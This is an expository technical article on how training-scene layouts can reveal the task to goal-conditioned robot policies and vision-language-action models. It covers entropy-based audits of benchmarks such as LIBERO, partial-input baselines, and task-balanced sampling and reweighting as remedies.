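# Procedural scene generation and task-balanced sampling against layout shortcuts

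## How a scene can give the task away

Many robots and simulated agents learn several tasks and are told which one to do at the start of each attempt. Suppose a robot trains at two tables, each with a mug and a bowl. People always ask for the mug at the left table and the bowl at the right. After training, the robot fetches the mug at the left table whatever anyone asks for, even the bowl, because the table alone was enough to identify the task during training.

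In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) produced this behaviour in a real robot, using camera positions instead of tables. Their training data paired one instruction with viewpoint A and another with viewpoint B. When they gave the robot B's instruction under viewpoint A, it carried out A's. They found similar behaviour in three robot models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million episodes from many separate datasets. When instructed in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, all three moved to pick up a Coke instead. The spoon and Coke tasks come from different parts of the pool.

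Procedural scene generation and task-balanced sampling are two ways of building training scenes so that the agent needs the goal input, the part of its input that states the task. The layout is the set of objects in the scene and the starting positions of those objects and the agent. In the story of the two tables, the layout reveals the task that the goal input was supposed to supply.

### Agents that take a goal as input

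A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. A goal-conditioned policy takes in the observed scene $s$ and a goal input $g$, and gives each possible action $a$ a probability, $\pi(a\mid s,g)$. The goal input may be a written instruction, a code number or a picture of the desired result. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, also calls this a "universal policy" because one policy serves every goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) treats each goal as a test that a state of the world passes or fails, and describes training such a policy by sampling goals and starting states from chosen distributions. This sampling largely decides whether the goal input will matter, because it sets which goals are paired with which starting states.

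In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a reward, which in the simplest case is 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. In imitation learning, it copies demonstrations. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, adjusts the policy to maximise the probability of the demonstrator's recorded actions, given the scene and the goal.

Most of the recent evidence on layouts that reveal tasks comes from imitation, and from vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a network pretrained on images and text from the web, which developers then fine-tune on robot data until it outputs movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey by Kadam and Parsa (2026), describes the usual inputs as camera images, an instruction and, for robot arms, readings of the robot's own joints. The output is typically a short run of future actions. The training objective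 does not guarantee that a VLA will do what the instruction asks, even though the base model already handles language.

### Why ignoring the goal can cost nothing

Behavioural cloning minimizes the average of $-\log_2 \pi(a\mid s,g)$ over the demonstrations. The lowest value any policy can reach is $H(a\mid s,g)$, the uncertainty about the demonstrator's action that remains for someone who knows both the scene and the goal. A policy that disregards the goal can get down to $H(a\mid s)$ and no further. So the price of disregarding it is the difference:

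$$H(a\mid s)-H(a\mid s,g)=I(a;g\mid s)\le H(T\mid s).$$

The middle term is the information that the goal input carries about the action beyond what the scene already tells. On the right, $T$ is the task and $H(T\mid s)$ is its conditional entropy, the number of bits of doubt about the task that remain for someone who sees the scene but does not hear the instruction:

$$H(T\mid s)=-\sum_{s}p(s)\sum_{T}p(T\mid s)\log_2 p(T\mid s).$$

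The bound assumes that differently worded goal inputs call for the same movement if they name the same task, as "fetch the mug" and "bring me the mug" do.

The task is always the mug at the left table and always the bowl at the right table, so each has probability 1 given its table. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the conditional entropy of the task given the scene is zero. A policy that ignores the instruction can then score as well as one that uses it perfectly. If one request in ten at each table were for the other object, the entropy would be 0.47 bits, and if requests were split evenly, it would be 1 bit. The training loss does little to encourage the policy to use the instruction unless the scene leaves this kind of uncertainty about the task.

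In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) state the same kind of bound for VLAs, with the instruction in place of the task. They point out that when each scene comes with a single instruction, a policy that uses only the images is already at the global minimum of the loss, so no gradient pushes it to use the words. Reinforcement learning alone does not fix this, because if the scene determines the task in every training episode, an agent that infers the task from the scene earns the same reward as one that reads it from the goal input.

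Robot datasets come close to this condition because of how people collect them. An operator usually sets up a scene and repeats one task in it many times. In an example from Lian and colleagues, the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet" when a cabinet is in view. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) similarly observes that demonstrators record only a few of the tasks a scene permits. For example, the robot could have fetched a bowl at the left table, but nobody demonstrated that task.

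Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave such habits the usual name, "shortcuts", in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Xing and colleagues make this precise for robots. They divide the factors that determine an observation into those that matter for the correct action and those that don't, and trace shortcuts to training data in which the two kinds are statistically dependent.

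Layout does not fit neatly into that division. An agent fetching a mug can ignore the background colour, but it has to know where the mug is. It needs the layout to work out how to do the task, but should not use it to guess which task to do. The designer therefore has to work on how layouts are paired with tasks, because hiding or scrambling the layout would remove information the agent needs.

### The LIBERO suites

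Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations by human operators. Kadam and Parsa call LIBERO the most widely reported VLA benchmark and list recent models with average scores between 97% and 99%.

Three of LIBERO's suites have ten tasks each but differ in how much the layout reveals. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share the same objects in the same arrangement, so only the instruction determines whether the robot should, for example, put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on. In LIBERO-Object, the robot always puts an item in a basket, but each task pairs its target with a different arrangement of other items. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate. The scene has two identical bowls, and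 the instruction identifies one by its position. The starting arrangement also differs from task to task, so it shows which bowl the demonstrator took even to a viewer who hasn't heard the instruction.

| Suite | Shared by all ten tasks | Different in each task | Doubt about the task, given the layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Objects and their arrangement | What to do | About 3.3 bits ($\log_2 10$) |
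| Object | Kind of action (item into basket) | Target and arrangement of items | Near 0 |
| Spatial | Objects and goal (bowl onto plate) | Starting arrangement | Near 0 |

Another suite, LIBERO-Long, has ten tasks with more steps, and Lian and colleagues report that each of its scenes also corresponds to one task. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the training data in two approximate equations. The task's entropy given the instruction is near zero, as it should be, but outside the Goal suite its entropy given the scene is also near zero.

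LIBERO's ordinary test does little to distinguish policies that follow the instruction from policies that infer the task from the layout. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a test of success, and divides the environment into its visual setting, its objects and their starting positions. The test tasks match the training tasks in all of these except the starting positions, which shift slightly. Both kinds of policy can therefore score equally well, and outside the Goal suite some policies do keep most of their success when the instruction is removed.

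In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished two shortcuts by leaving LIBERO-Object scenes unchanged, asking for a different object in each, and recording where the gripper first closed. Three of the six VLAs went to the location used in the scene's original task. This is the scene shortcut, in which the model infers the task from the layout and ignores the goal input. The other three mostly showed an instruction shortcut, using the instruction to recall where the requested object had been in training.

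When the layout determines the task, a policy can ignore the instruction and still fit the training data, but it does not necessarily learn to do so. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tried to create this shortcut deliberately. They fine-tuned OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, on the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations with a coloured square painted in the corner of every main-camera image, one colour per task. The square identified the task in every training frame, so by the entropy argument the instruction was redundant. But when they gave the trained policy an instruction that contradicted the square, it carried out the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares.

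Their explanation is that the pretrained model could already use the instruction, which was enough to fit the demonstrations before it learned anything from the square. If two cues are each sufficient, the model would then rely on the one it can use first, which is often the scene. Fang and colleagues note that an instruction takes up dozens of tokens (the units in which the network receives its input) while the images take up hundreds or thousands, and Xing and colleagues argue that networks learn simple, highly variable features first. A small painted square may be an unusually weak cue, and the experiment covered only one model after about 15,000 training steps. In the experiment by Xing and colleagues, the model did rely on camera position. A designer can use entropy to find where a shortcut is possible, but has to test the trained agent to find out whether it uses the shortcut.

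### What randomizing and balancing change

The training data can be written as a joint distribution over layout $L$, task $T$ and action $a$:

$$p(L,T,a)=p(L)\;p(T\mid L)\;p(a\mid L,T).$$

The last factor describes how to do each task in each layout, which is what the agent should learn. Whoever builds the training set controls the other two factors, and the common remedies act on different parts of the formula.

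Procedural generation means producing scenes by an algorithm with random choices instead of by hand. It spreads out $p(L)$, so the agent meets many layouts, but it can leave $p(T\mid L)$ unchanged. LIBERO comes from a procedural generator that could in principle produce endless tasks. The generator writes the instruction first, then picks a matching scene and specifies where the objects start. In the example file that Liu and colleagues print, the bowl may start anywhere within a square about five centimetres wide. Such a generator could build a thousand new versions of the left table and attach a request for the mug to every one.

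Domain randomization draws properties of a simulated scene, such as textures, lighting or camera position, at random during training. This adds a variable for appearance to the formula and makes that variable independent of both layout and task. RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots covered in Kadam and Parsa's survey, varies clutter, lighting, background, table height and the wording of instructions. Randomizing the tablecloths would stop a robot from using them to tell the two tables apart, but it could still identify the left table if the mug and bowl there were in a recognizable arrangement.

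Task-balanced sampling changes $p(T\mid L)$ directly. The designer groups scenes into layout types, each with a common furniture plan, object set or arrangement rule, and draws episodes so that every feasible task is equally frequent within each type. With $n$ feasible tasks, the uncertainty about the task given the layout type rises to $\log_2 n$ bits. At the left table, half the requests would be for the bowl, so a robot that always fetched the mug would fail half the time. In reinforcement learning, the sampler can issue the other goal, but imitation learning requires a demonstration of it, because reweighting existing data cannot supply a scene-task pair that nobody recorded.

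Balance within a layout type still leaves a gap, because the agent sees the particular scene and not the type. Write $K$ for the type. Since the exact layout determines its type,

$$H(T\mid L)\le H(T\mid K),$$

and the left side can be zero while the right side is as large as the designer could wish. Suppose the generator asks for the mug and the bowl equally often at the left table, but places whichever object it is about to ask for first, near the middle, and fits the other in around it. A count of tasks per table shows perfect balance. The object in the middle still gives the task away in every scene, and the robot can again do without the instruction. Random tablecloths and a thousand new tables would leave that cue in place. Does randomizing scenes, then, remove the cue that reveals the task, or does it move the cue somewhere harder to see?

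## Measuring what the layout reveals before training

A designer can answer part of that question before training the agent, because any cue that gives the task away is a regularity in the training episodes. The audit needs a record of each episode's scene and task, and it has four steps:

1. Count how often each task occurs in each layout type.
2. From the counts, compute how many bits the layout type reveals about the task.
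3. Train a classifier to guess the task from the first camera frame, and test it on episodes left out of its training.
4. Train a policy without the goal input, and compare its success with chance and with the success of a policy that receives the goal.

Counting takes almost no effort but covers only the features the designer listed. The classifier and the policy receive the whole image, so they can detect cues the designer missed.

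### Counting tasks against layout types

The mutual information between the task $T$ and the layout type $K$ is the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other:

$$I(T;K)=\sum_{T,K}p(T,K)\log_2\frac{p(T,K)}{p(T)\,p(K)}=H(T)-H(T\mid K).$$

When both tables have the same number of episodes, the location reveals the full 1 bit if each table has only its usual request, 0.53 bits if one request in ten is for the other object, and 0 bits if requests are evenly split.

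The counting is easy in simulated benchmarks because their scene files already list what the auditor needs. Liu and colleagues print an example file that contains the instruction, the region where each object may start and the condition for success. The cabinet starts within a square two centimetres wide, and the plate starts within a five-centimetre square about 25 centimetres from the bowl's starting region.

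Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, parsed these files for four LIBERO suites. They counted one scene for the ten Goal tasks, ten scenes for the ten Object tasks and nine scenes for the ten Long tasks. If all tasks are equally frequent, identifying the task takes 3.32 bits of information in each suite. The scene reveals none of these bits in Goal and all of them in Object. In Long it reveals 3.12 bits, because two tasks share a scene, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty in a fifth of the episodes.

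In the Spatial suite, how much the layout reveals about the task depends on how a layout type is defined. Trinh and colleagues count a single scene, since all ten tasks share the same furniture and objects, and by that count the layout reveals nothing. If the auditor instead treats each task's starting arrangement as its own type, the layout reveals all 3.32 bits. The second count is the relevant one, because policies trained without instructions, described below, succeed in about 90% of Spatial episodes. The tally is therefore worth repeating under several definitions, such as furniture plan, object set and the starting region of each object.

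Very fine definitions cause a different problem. If the auditor records exact coordinates, every episode has its own layout, so each layout occurs with exactly one task and the formula returns $H(T)$ however well the generator balances its tasks. Even coarse types give a value somewhat above zero by chance. With ten tasks, ten types and 500 episodes, the expected value is about 0.12 bits when task and type are unrelated. Shuffling the task labels among the episodes and recomputing shows how much of a measured value is due to chance.

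### Pooling datasets that share little

Large robot datasets combine many separate collections, which can create a cue that no single collection contains. Xing and colleagues calculated the strength of this cue for two equally large sub-datasets. Let $u$ be the factors that matter for the action, such as the target's position and the matching instruction, and $v$ a factor that doesn't, such as the camera viewpoint. Within each sub-dataset, $u$ and $v$ are independent, and the two sub-datasets share no values of either.

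Identifying $u$ takes 1 bit to say which sub-dataset it comes from, plus the average uncertainty within a sub-dataset. The same holds for $v$:

$$H(u)=1+\tfrac12\big[H(u_1)+H(u_2)\big],\qquad H(v)=1+\tfrac12\big[H(v_1)+H(v_2)\big].$$

Someone who sees the viewpoint knows which sub-dataset the episode belongs to. Within that sub-dataset the viewpoint is independent of the position, so it reveals nothing more, and $I(u;v)$ is exactly 1 bit. Xing and colleagues divide this by the mean of the two entropies to get a normalized value between 0 and 1:

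$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u;v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{2}{2+C/2}=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up four entropies, that of $u$ and that of $v$ inside each of the two parts.

If each sub-dataset has one position and one viewpoint, all four entropies are zero and the normalized value is 1.0. If each has five equally frequent positions and four equally frequent viewpoints, $C=2\log_2 5+2\log_2 4\approx 8.64$, and the normalized value falls to about 0.32.

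The raw mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, so diversity within each sub-dataset dilutes the cue without removing it. Identifying one of the ten positions in the larger example takes 3.32 bits, of which the viewpoint supplies 1. A policy that relied on the viewpoint alone would pick the right position only one time in five, and it would have to find the other 2.32 bits elsewhere to reduce its training loss further. In training experiments by Xing and colleagues, more diversity did reduce reliance on the viewpoint. But the viewpoint still rules out half the positions, and a policy that has learned this can go wrong when a target from one half appears under a viewpoint from the other. The raw mutual information also grows with the number of sub-datasets, and is $\log_2 m$ bits for $m$ equally large ones that share no values.

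Overlap between the sub-datasets, by contrast, can lower the raw figure. Suppose one camera records requests for the mug and a cup equally often, and the other records the bowl and the cup. Half the requests are now for the cup and reveal nothing about the camera, so the mutual information drops from 1 bit to 0.5. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound for such cases:

$$\bar I(u,v)\le\frac{4-C_{\text{int}}}{C+4-C_{\text{int}}}.$$

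$C_{\text{int}}$ is the sum of the probabilities that each sub-dataset assigns to shared values of $u$ and of $v$. It ranges from 0, when the sub-datasets share no values, to 4, when they share all of them. In the cup example, $C=2$ and $C_{\text{int}}=1$, so the bound is 0.6, while the exact value is 0.4.

The proof requires each shared value to be equally frequent in both sub-datasets, a condition that Xing and colleagues do not state. Suppose one operator asks for the mug 90% of the time and, independently, uses the left camera 90% of the time, while a second operator does each 10% of the time, also independently. All objects and cameras occur in both halves of the data, so the bound is 0. The true mutual information is 0.32 bits, because a left-camera image probably comes from the first operator, who probably asked for the mug. An auditor should therefore compute the mutual information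 from the counts rather than assume it is zero because every value occurs in both sub-datasets.

### Diversity and disparity in Open X-Embodiment

To see how closely Open X-Embodiment resembles this model of disjoint parts, Xing and colleagues took a curated selection of 27 of its sub-datasets. They used two pretrained image networks to turn the first image of each episode into a list of features, scaled to length 1. Their diversity measure for a sub-dataset $D$ compares random pairs of its images $x$ and $y$:

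$$S_{\text{diversity}}(D)=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\big[e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^2}\big]}.$$

The constant $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. A sub-dataset of identical images scores 1, and one with $k$ equally common and very different images scores about $k$ when $t$ is large, so the measure roughly counts distinct scenes. The disparity measure applies the same formula to pairs of images from different sub-datasets, so a high value means the sub-datasets have few near matches between them.

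The robot sub-datasets scored far lower on diversity than collections of ordinary images such as ImageNet and COCO. Even DROID, a newer robot dataset designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower than those collections. Disparity between the robot sub-datasets was higher than between the image collections when only near matches counted, but lower when looser resemblance also counted. Xing and colleagues explain that indoor tabletops all look broadly alike, but images from different laboratories almost never match closely. Instructions also overlap little. Only 165 of 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7% of sub-dataset pairs share any task. The pool is therefore close to the disjoint case, in which recognizing the laboratory narrows down the task.

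These measures compare images only with other images, not with tasks, so they indicate a risk without measuring what the layout reveals. LIBERO-Goal would score very low on diversity because its episodes all start from nearly the same picture, yet that picture does not reveal the task. Xing and colleagues found similar differences among three sub-datasets, all of which are fragmented. The images in Language Table form clusters because the lighting changed occasionally, independently of the task. In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, people's activity changed the background at the same times as the task changed. CMU Stretch consists of separate scenes, each with its own tasks. Only the last two contain a cue to the task, and distinguishing them from Language Table requires counting the tasks in each cluster. Xing and colleagues also could not measure how varied the target positions and grasps are, and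 they do not identify which cues the large policies use.

### Guessing the task from the first frame

A classifier spares the auditor the choice of layout types because it works directly from the image. It receives the first frame $x$ of an episode and gives each task a probability $q(T\mid x)$. Apart from sampling error, its average loss on held-out episodes cannot be lower than the real uncertainty about the task, which gives a lower bound on what the image reveals:

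$$I(T;x)\ \ge\ H(T)-\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(T\mid x)\big].$$

If there are ten equally frequent tasks and the held-out loss is 0.5 bits, the first frame reveals at least 2.8 of the 3.3 bits.

The restriction to the first frame matters because the scene shortcut depends on how uncertain the instruction is before the arm moves. Later frames show the arm approaching its target, which reveals the task however well balanced the dataset is. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) assumes, rather than measures, that in most VLA datasets the image almost determines the instruction for the majority of frames. Because this claim covers whole episodes, it could hold even for LIBERO-Goal, where the arm's movement soon reveals the task.

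In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained such a classifier as part of a small policy with 48.9 million parameters. In a version of the policy that received no language, the classifier identified the task from the first frame in 8.6% of LIBERO-Goal episodes, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten tasks.

On RoboTwin 2.0, the same kind of classifier identified the task without language with 99.96% accuracy in clean scenes and 99.92% in scenes with random distractor objects, textures and lighting. The benchmark has 50 tasks, such as clicking a bell or lifting a pot. The randomization changed how the scenes looked but left the task about as easy to identify.

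### Training a policy without the goal input

The most direct check is to measure how well a policy performs when it never receives the goal. Language model researchers call this a partial-input baseline. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes training a new model from scratch and testing it, with all but a chosen part of the input removed from both training and test examples. For a robot, the chosen part is the camera images and joint readings.

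Without the goal, the best a policy can do is carry out the most frequent task in each layout. Its chance level is therefore

$$\sum_L p(L)\,\max_T\, p(T\mid L).$$

Always guessing the most common task in each layout scores $1/n$ when every layout has $n$ equally frequent tasks. With two tables, where nine in ten requests at each are for that table's usual object, it scores 90%. If a policy that isn't given the goal also scores 90% there, its score reflects only the imbalance already visible in the task counts.

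Success also depends on how well the policy can perform the movements, so the audit needs a second policy that does receive the goal. Lian and colleagues trained a policy on images alone and tested it on 24 tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa simulator. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, close to the 47.8% achieved by the same model trained with instructions.

They also trained both kinds of policy on all four LIBERO suites at once. The results appear below next to those of Xie and Alanwar, who used policies trained with instructions and, at test time, either replaced the letters in the instructions at random or left the text empty.

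| Suite | Scenes for ten tasks (Trinh and colleagues) | Trained with instructions (Lian and colleagues) | Trained without instructions (Lian and colleagues) | OpenVLA-OFT, unreadable at test (Xie and Alanwar) | π0.5, unreadable at test (Xie and Alanwar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 97.4% | 9.8% | 10% | 7–12% |
| Spatial | 1 | 97.8% | 90.2% | 82–86% | 76–79% |
| Object | 10 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 100% | 62–72% |
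| Long | 9 | 92.0% | 86.0% | not tested | not tested |

A policy trained without instructions succeeds more often when the layout reveals more about the task, provided that the starting arrangements in Spatial count as different layouts. Where ten tasks share one arrangement, this policy performs at chance. Elsewhere, its success rate is within eight percentage points of that of the policy trained with instructions.

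Chen, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with their much smaller policy, which they also trained on all four suites together and tested 50 times per task. Removing language from training cut success on Goal from 95.8% to 9.2% but lowered it by at most 11.2 points on the other suites. First-frame classifier accuracy was close to policy success on every suite. On RoboTwin, where the classifier could identify nearly every task from the scene, removing language raised success slightly, from 75.8% to 78.5% in clean scenes and from 73.4% to 76.1% in randomized ones. The team tested each task 100 times in each setting but trained each version only once, so the small gains could come from chance differences between training runs.

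Xie and Alanwar first tested OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with a revised fine-tuning method. The figures in the table come from a single policy trained on all four suites and tested from five starting states per task, or about 50 episodes for each suite and kind of unreadable instruction. With so few episodes, the 10% on Goal is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 21%, and the 100% on Object with a true rate above about 93%, but these margins are small compared with the difference between the suites.

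When a policy trained only on the Goal suite could not read the instruction, it defaulted to one task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it, and succeeded only when that was the task requested.

Real-robot datasets rarely allow this comparison, because the original scenes are no longer available for a test. Lian and colleagues instead compared training losses on two large collections of real demonstrations, BridgeData V2 and Fractal. The policy without instructions reached a loss of 0.13, and the one with instructions reached 0.08. They call these losses comparable and take this as a sign that the images contain cues. This evidence is weaker than the LIBERO results, because the loss measures error in predicting movements, not information in bits. There is also no loss reported for a policy that sees neither image nor instruction, so the gap does not show how much of the task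 the images reveal.

Blanking the instruction at test time takes less work than training a second policy, but it only shows whether the trained policy uses the instruction in some way. *ManipScope* (2026) reports runs on three RoboTwin tasks in which the robot stacks or sorts blocks. Each task has one fixed goal, so the policy doesn't need the instruction to identify which block to pick. Even so, success fell from 161 of 200 runs with the usual instructions to 71 of 200 with an empty one. A policy can learn to use a redundant instruction as a cue for a routine, and it may never have been trained on empty instructions. A drop in success after blanking therefore doesn't show that the layout hides the task. To audit the scenes, the designer has to train a policy without the goal from the start.

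High success without the goal also needs careful interpretation, because a policy trained with the goal may still use it, as the painted-squares experiment showed. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT had a perfect success rate without readable instructions, but π0.5, another VLA, failed in about a third of the episodes.

Researchers have found the same gap in language models between what a model could ignore and what it does ignore. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained one model on the hypothesis alone and another on both sentences. On SNLI, a standard dataset, the hypothesis-only model reached 70% accuracy and the model trained on both sentences reached 91%.

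They then picked 600 examples from SNLI and a related dataset, all of which simple models had answered correctly from superficial cues, and rewrote the context to change the right answer. The model trained on the full input gave the new answer in 75% to 90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of change, and in 42% for the eighth. It had learned to use the context even though it could often have answered correctly without it.

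### What a clean result can miss

Scenes may still contain a cue even if the counts look balanced and the classifier and the policy without a goal both stay near chance. One possible reason is a weak classifier. In one version of Chen, Yang and colleagues' policy, the inputs included the instruction, which completely determines the task, but a penalty on the visual features suppressed much of their detail. The attached classifier named the right task in only 69.6% of LIBERO-Goal episodes. An auditor who didn't know about the instruction might have concluded that nearly a third of the tasks were unreadable. A low score therefore sets no upper limit on what the scene reveals, and a larger classifier or one trained on more data may find more.

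This matters most if the designer uses the classifier as a filter and discards every scene in which it guesses the task correctly. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a language dataset whose wrong answers were chosen to fool a group of simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger model, then solved the dataset easily. Such a filter removes only the cues that its own classifier can find, and the agent in training, usually a much larger network, may find others.

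Other cues go undetected when a model sees only part of the input. Feng and colleagues built a dataset in which every hypothesis occurs three times, once with each possible answer, and replaced the premise with the answer itself. A model that sees only the hypothesis cannot beat chance, but one that also sees the premise can label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

They found a milder case in SNLI. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise, which gives a person almost nothing to reason from, raised accuracy to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong.

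The instruction shortcut is the equivalent for a robot. LIBERO-Goal passes every check in this audit, but its objects start in nearly the same places in every episode, so a robot can recall where to move from the instruction alone. Training a model without the instruction cannot reveal this shortcut. To find it, the auditor has to make a second tally that groups target positions by instruction, and check how widely they vary within each group.

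## Giving each layout several tasks

If the audit shows that layouts reveal the task, the designer can use task-balanced sampling, which makes $p(T\mid L)$ uniform over the tasks that a layout allows. Whether a generator achieves this depends largely on the order of its random choices.

### Drawing the layout before the goal

It seems natural to choose the goal first and then find or build a scene for it. LIBERO's generator works in this order, and so does an operator who sets the table for the demonstration they are about to record. By Bayes' rule,

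$$p(T\mid L)\propto p(T)\,p(L\mid T),$$

so the scene reveals the task whenever different tasks lead to different scenes.

Suppose every kitchen in a simulator has a mug and a bowl, and one in ten also has a kettle. The generator picks one of the three objects to request, with equal probability, and then a random kitchen that contains it. All the kettle requests go to kitchens with a kettle, but only a tenth of the other requests do, so 83% of the requests in those kitchens are for the kettle. An agent that ignores its instructions and fetches the kettle wherever there is one, and the mug everywhere else, will succeed in 63% of episodes.

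The remedy is to reverse the order:

1. Draw a complete scene, including the position of every object and the agent's own starting position.
2. List the goals that the agent could achieve from there, and discard the scene if there are fewer than two.
3. Draw one of these goals, each with equal probability.
4. Write the goal input and, for imitation learning, record a demonstration.

With $k$ feasible goals, a policy that ignores the goal input then succeeds at most $1/k$ of the time. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) builds a benchmark on this limit by adding new requests to LIBERO's scenes. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally requires each scene to have at least two plausible goals, only one of which fits the instruction.

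The drawback of drawing the layout first is that rare objects stay rare. In the kitchen example, only 3% of requests would be for the kettle. Some generators compensate when choosing the goal. *ProcTHOR* (2022), which generates houses for training navigation agents, draws the house first and lists the target types the agent can reach in it. With probability 0.2 it then picks one of these at random, and otherwise it picks the type it has sampled least often so far. *SPOC* (2023) also chooses among the objects available in the scene, with weights inversely proportional to how often each has already been a target.

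Both rules even out the tasks over the whole training set but unbalance them within a house. The table shows the effect of both rules in the kitchen example.

| Sampling rule | Kettle's share of requests in kitchens that have one | Kettle's share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Goal first, then a kitchen that has it | 83% | 33% |
| Kitchen first, then ProcTHOR's rule | 87% | 9% |
| Kitchen first, then SPOC's weights | 75% | 8% |
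| Kitchen first, then a uniform choice | 33% | 3% |
| The same, with kettle kitchens in half the draws | 33% | 17% |

The last row shows the safer correction. If the kettle comes up too rarely, the generator should draw kitchens with a kettle more often and keep the choice of goal within each kitchen uniform. The leak may do little harm for a navigation agent, which often can't see the rare object from where it starts. It may do more harm for a robot arm, which usually has the whole table in view.

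The scene, including the robot's starting pose, also has to be complete before the generator chooses the goal. *FetchMan* (2026), a pipeline for humanoid robots, samples a house, then a target object, and then the robot's starting pose. It places the robot within a set distance of the target, facing within about 29 degrees of it, with the target visible. A policy could therefore narrow down the target from the robot's starting direction. *MolmoB0T* (2026) starts with one of more than 200,000 finished indoor scenes but adds objects as the task requires. If it adds only what the task needs, the added objects are a clue to the task.

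### Reweighting demonstrations that already exist

A simulator can draw new episodes in any proportion, but someone who inherits recorded demonstrations has to start from the counts as they are. Suppose the two tables from the opening example have supplied 200 episodes:

| | Mug | Bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Left table | 90 | 10 |
| Right table | 10 | 90 |

Each task has 100 episodes, so the tasks are balanced overall, but the table still provides the usual 0.53 bits of information about the task, and guessing the task from it is correct 90% of the time.

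Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, distinguish balancing the labels from balancing the labels jointly with a second factor, and only joint balancing makes the two independent. In terms of tasks and layouts, it gives each episode the weight

$$w(T,L)=\frac{p(T)\,p(L)}{p(T,L)}.$$

An episode with the mug at the left table gets a weight of $0.5\times0.5/0.45\approx0.56$, and one with the bowl there gets $0.25/0.05=5$. The weights in each cell then add up to 50, so an episode's table does not predict its task in the weighted data.

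The price is precision. An average over unequally weighted episodes is only as precise as one over a smaller number of equally weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{200^2}{180\times0.56^2+20\times5^2}\approx 72.$$

Twenty episodes carry half of the total weight. The designer could instead repeat the rare episodes, discard common ones or record new ones. All of these also reduce the 0.53 bits to zero, but they leave the policy with very different amounts of data.

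| Method | Draws or episodes per cell | Distinct episodes in each rare cell | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight the loss | 90 or 10 | 10 | 72 |
| Repeat each rare episode nine times | 90 | 10 | 72 |
| Keep ten episodes per cell | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Record 80 more in each rare cell | 90 | 90 | 360 |

Reweighting gives a larger effective sample size than discarding data, but it can work worse for large neural networks. A network that fits every demonstration has a loss near zero on each one, so multiplying those losses by weights has little effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affect deep networks early in training, but that the effect fades later if the network can separate the training examples.

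Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that this favours shortcuts because large networks tend towards solutions that memorize fewer examples. At the two tables, a policy could fit all 200 episodes by using the table to choose the task and memorizing the 20 exceptions. With ten episodes per cell, it would have to memorize 20 out of 40, so the shortcut would save much less memorization. In their experiments on two image datasets, discarding some of the majority examples gave low error on the minority groups, while giving minority examples more weight did not.

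Repeating rare examples carries a similar risk. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that on two datasets, repetition and reweighting by class both raised accuracy on the worst-served group at first, but that accuracy collapsed during long training, probably because the network overfitted the few rare examples. Discarding data did harm on a third dataset, where it removed examples from an already small group. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) nevertheless reviews earlier work and finds resampling and reweighting competitive on common benchmarks. All of this evidence comes from classifiers, so it does not settle which method is best for robot policies, but it is a reason to compare the methods and to stop training early.

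### Recording the missing combinations

Recording new demonstrations avoids repeating the same ten episodes. The two tables would need 160 extra recordings, though an operator who had planned ahead could have recorded 50 per cell within the original 200.

With a real robot, the operator can return it to the same starting point and demonstrate a different task. *InfraVLA* (2026) does this for a navigation robot that also receives images from building cameras, to make the policy use those images. It also oversamples the short stretches of data in which the same observation calls for different actions, so that they make up about half of the training samples. This matters in long demonstrations, where the later frames reveal the task anyway. Even when the episodes are perfectly balanced across tasks, the policy may need its goal input in only a small share of the frames.

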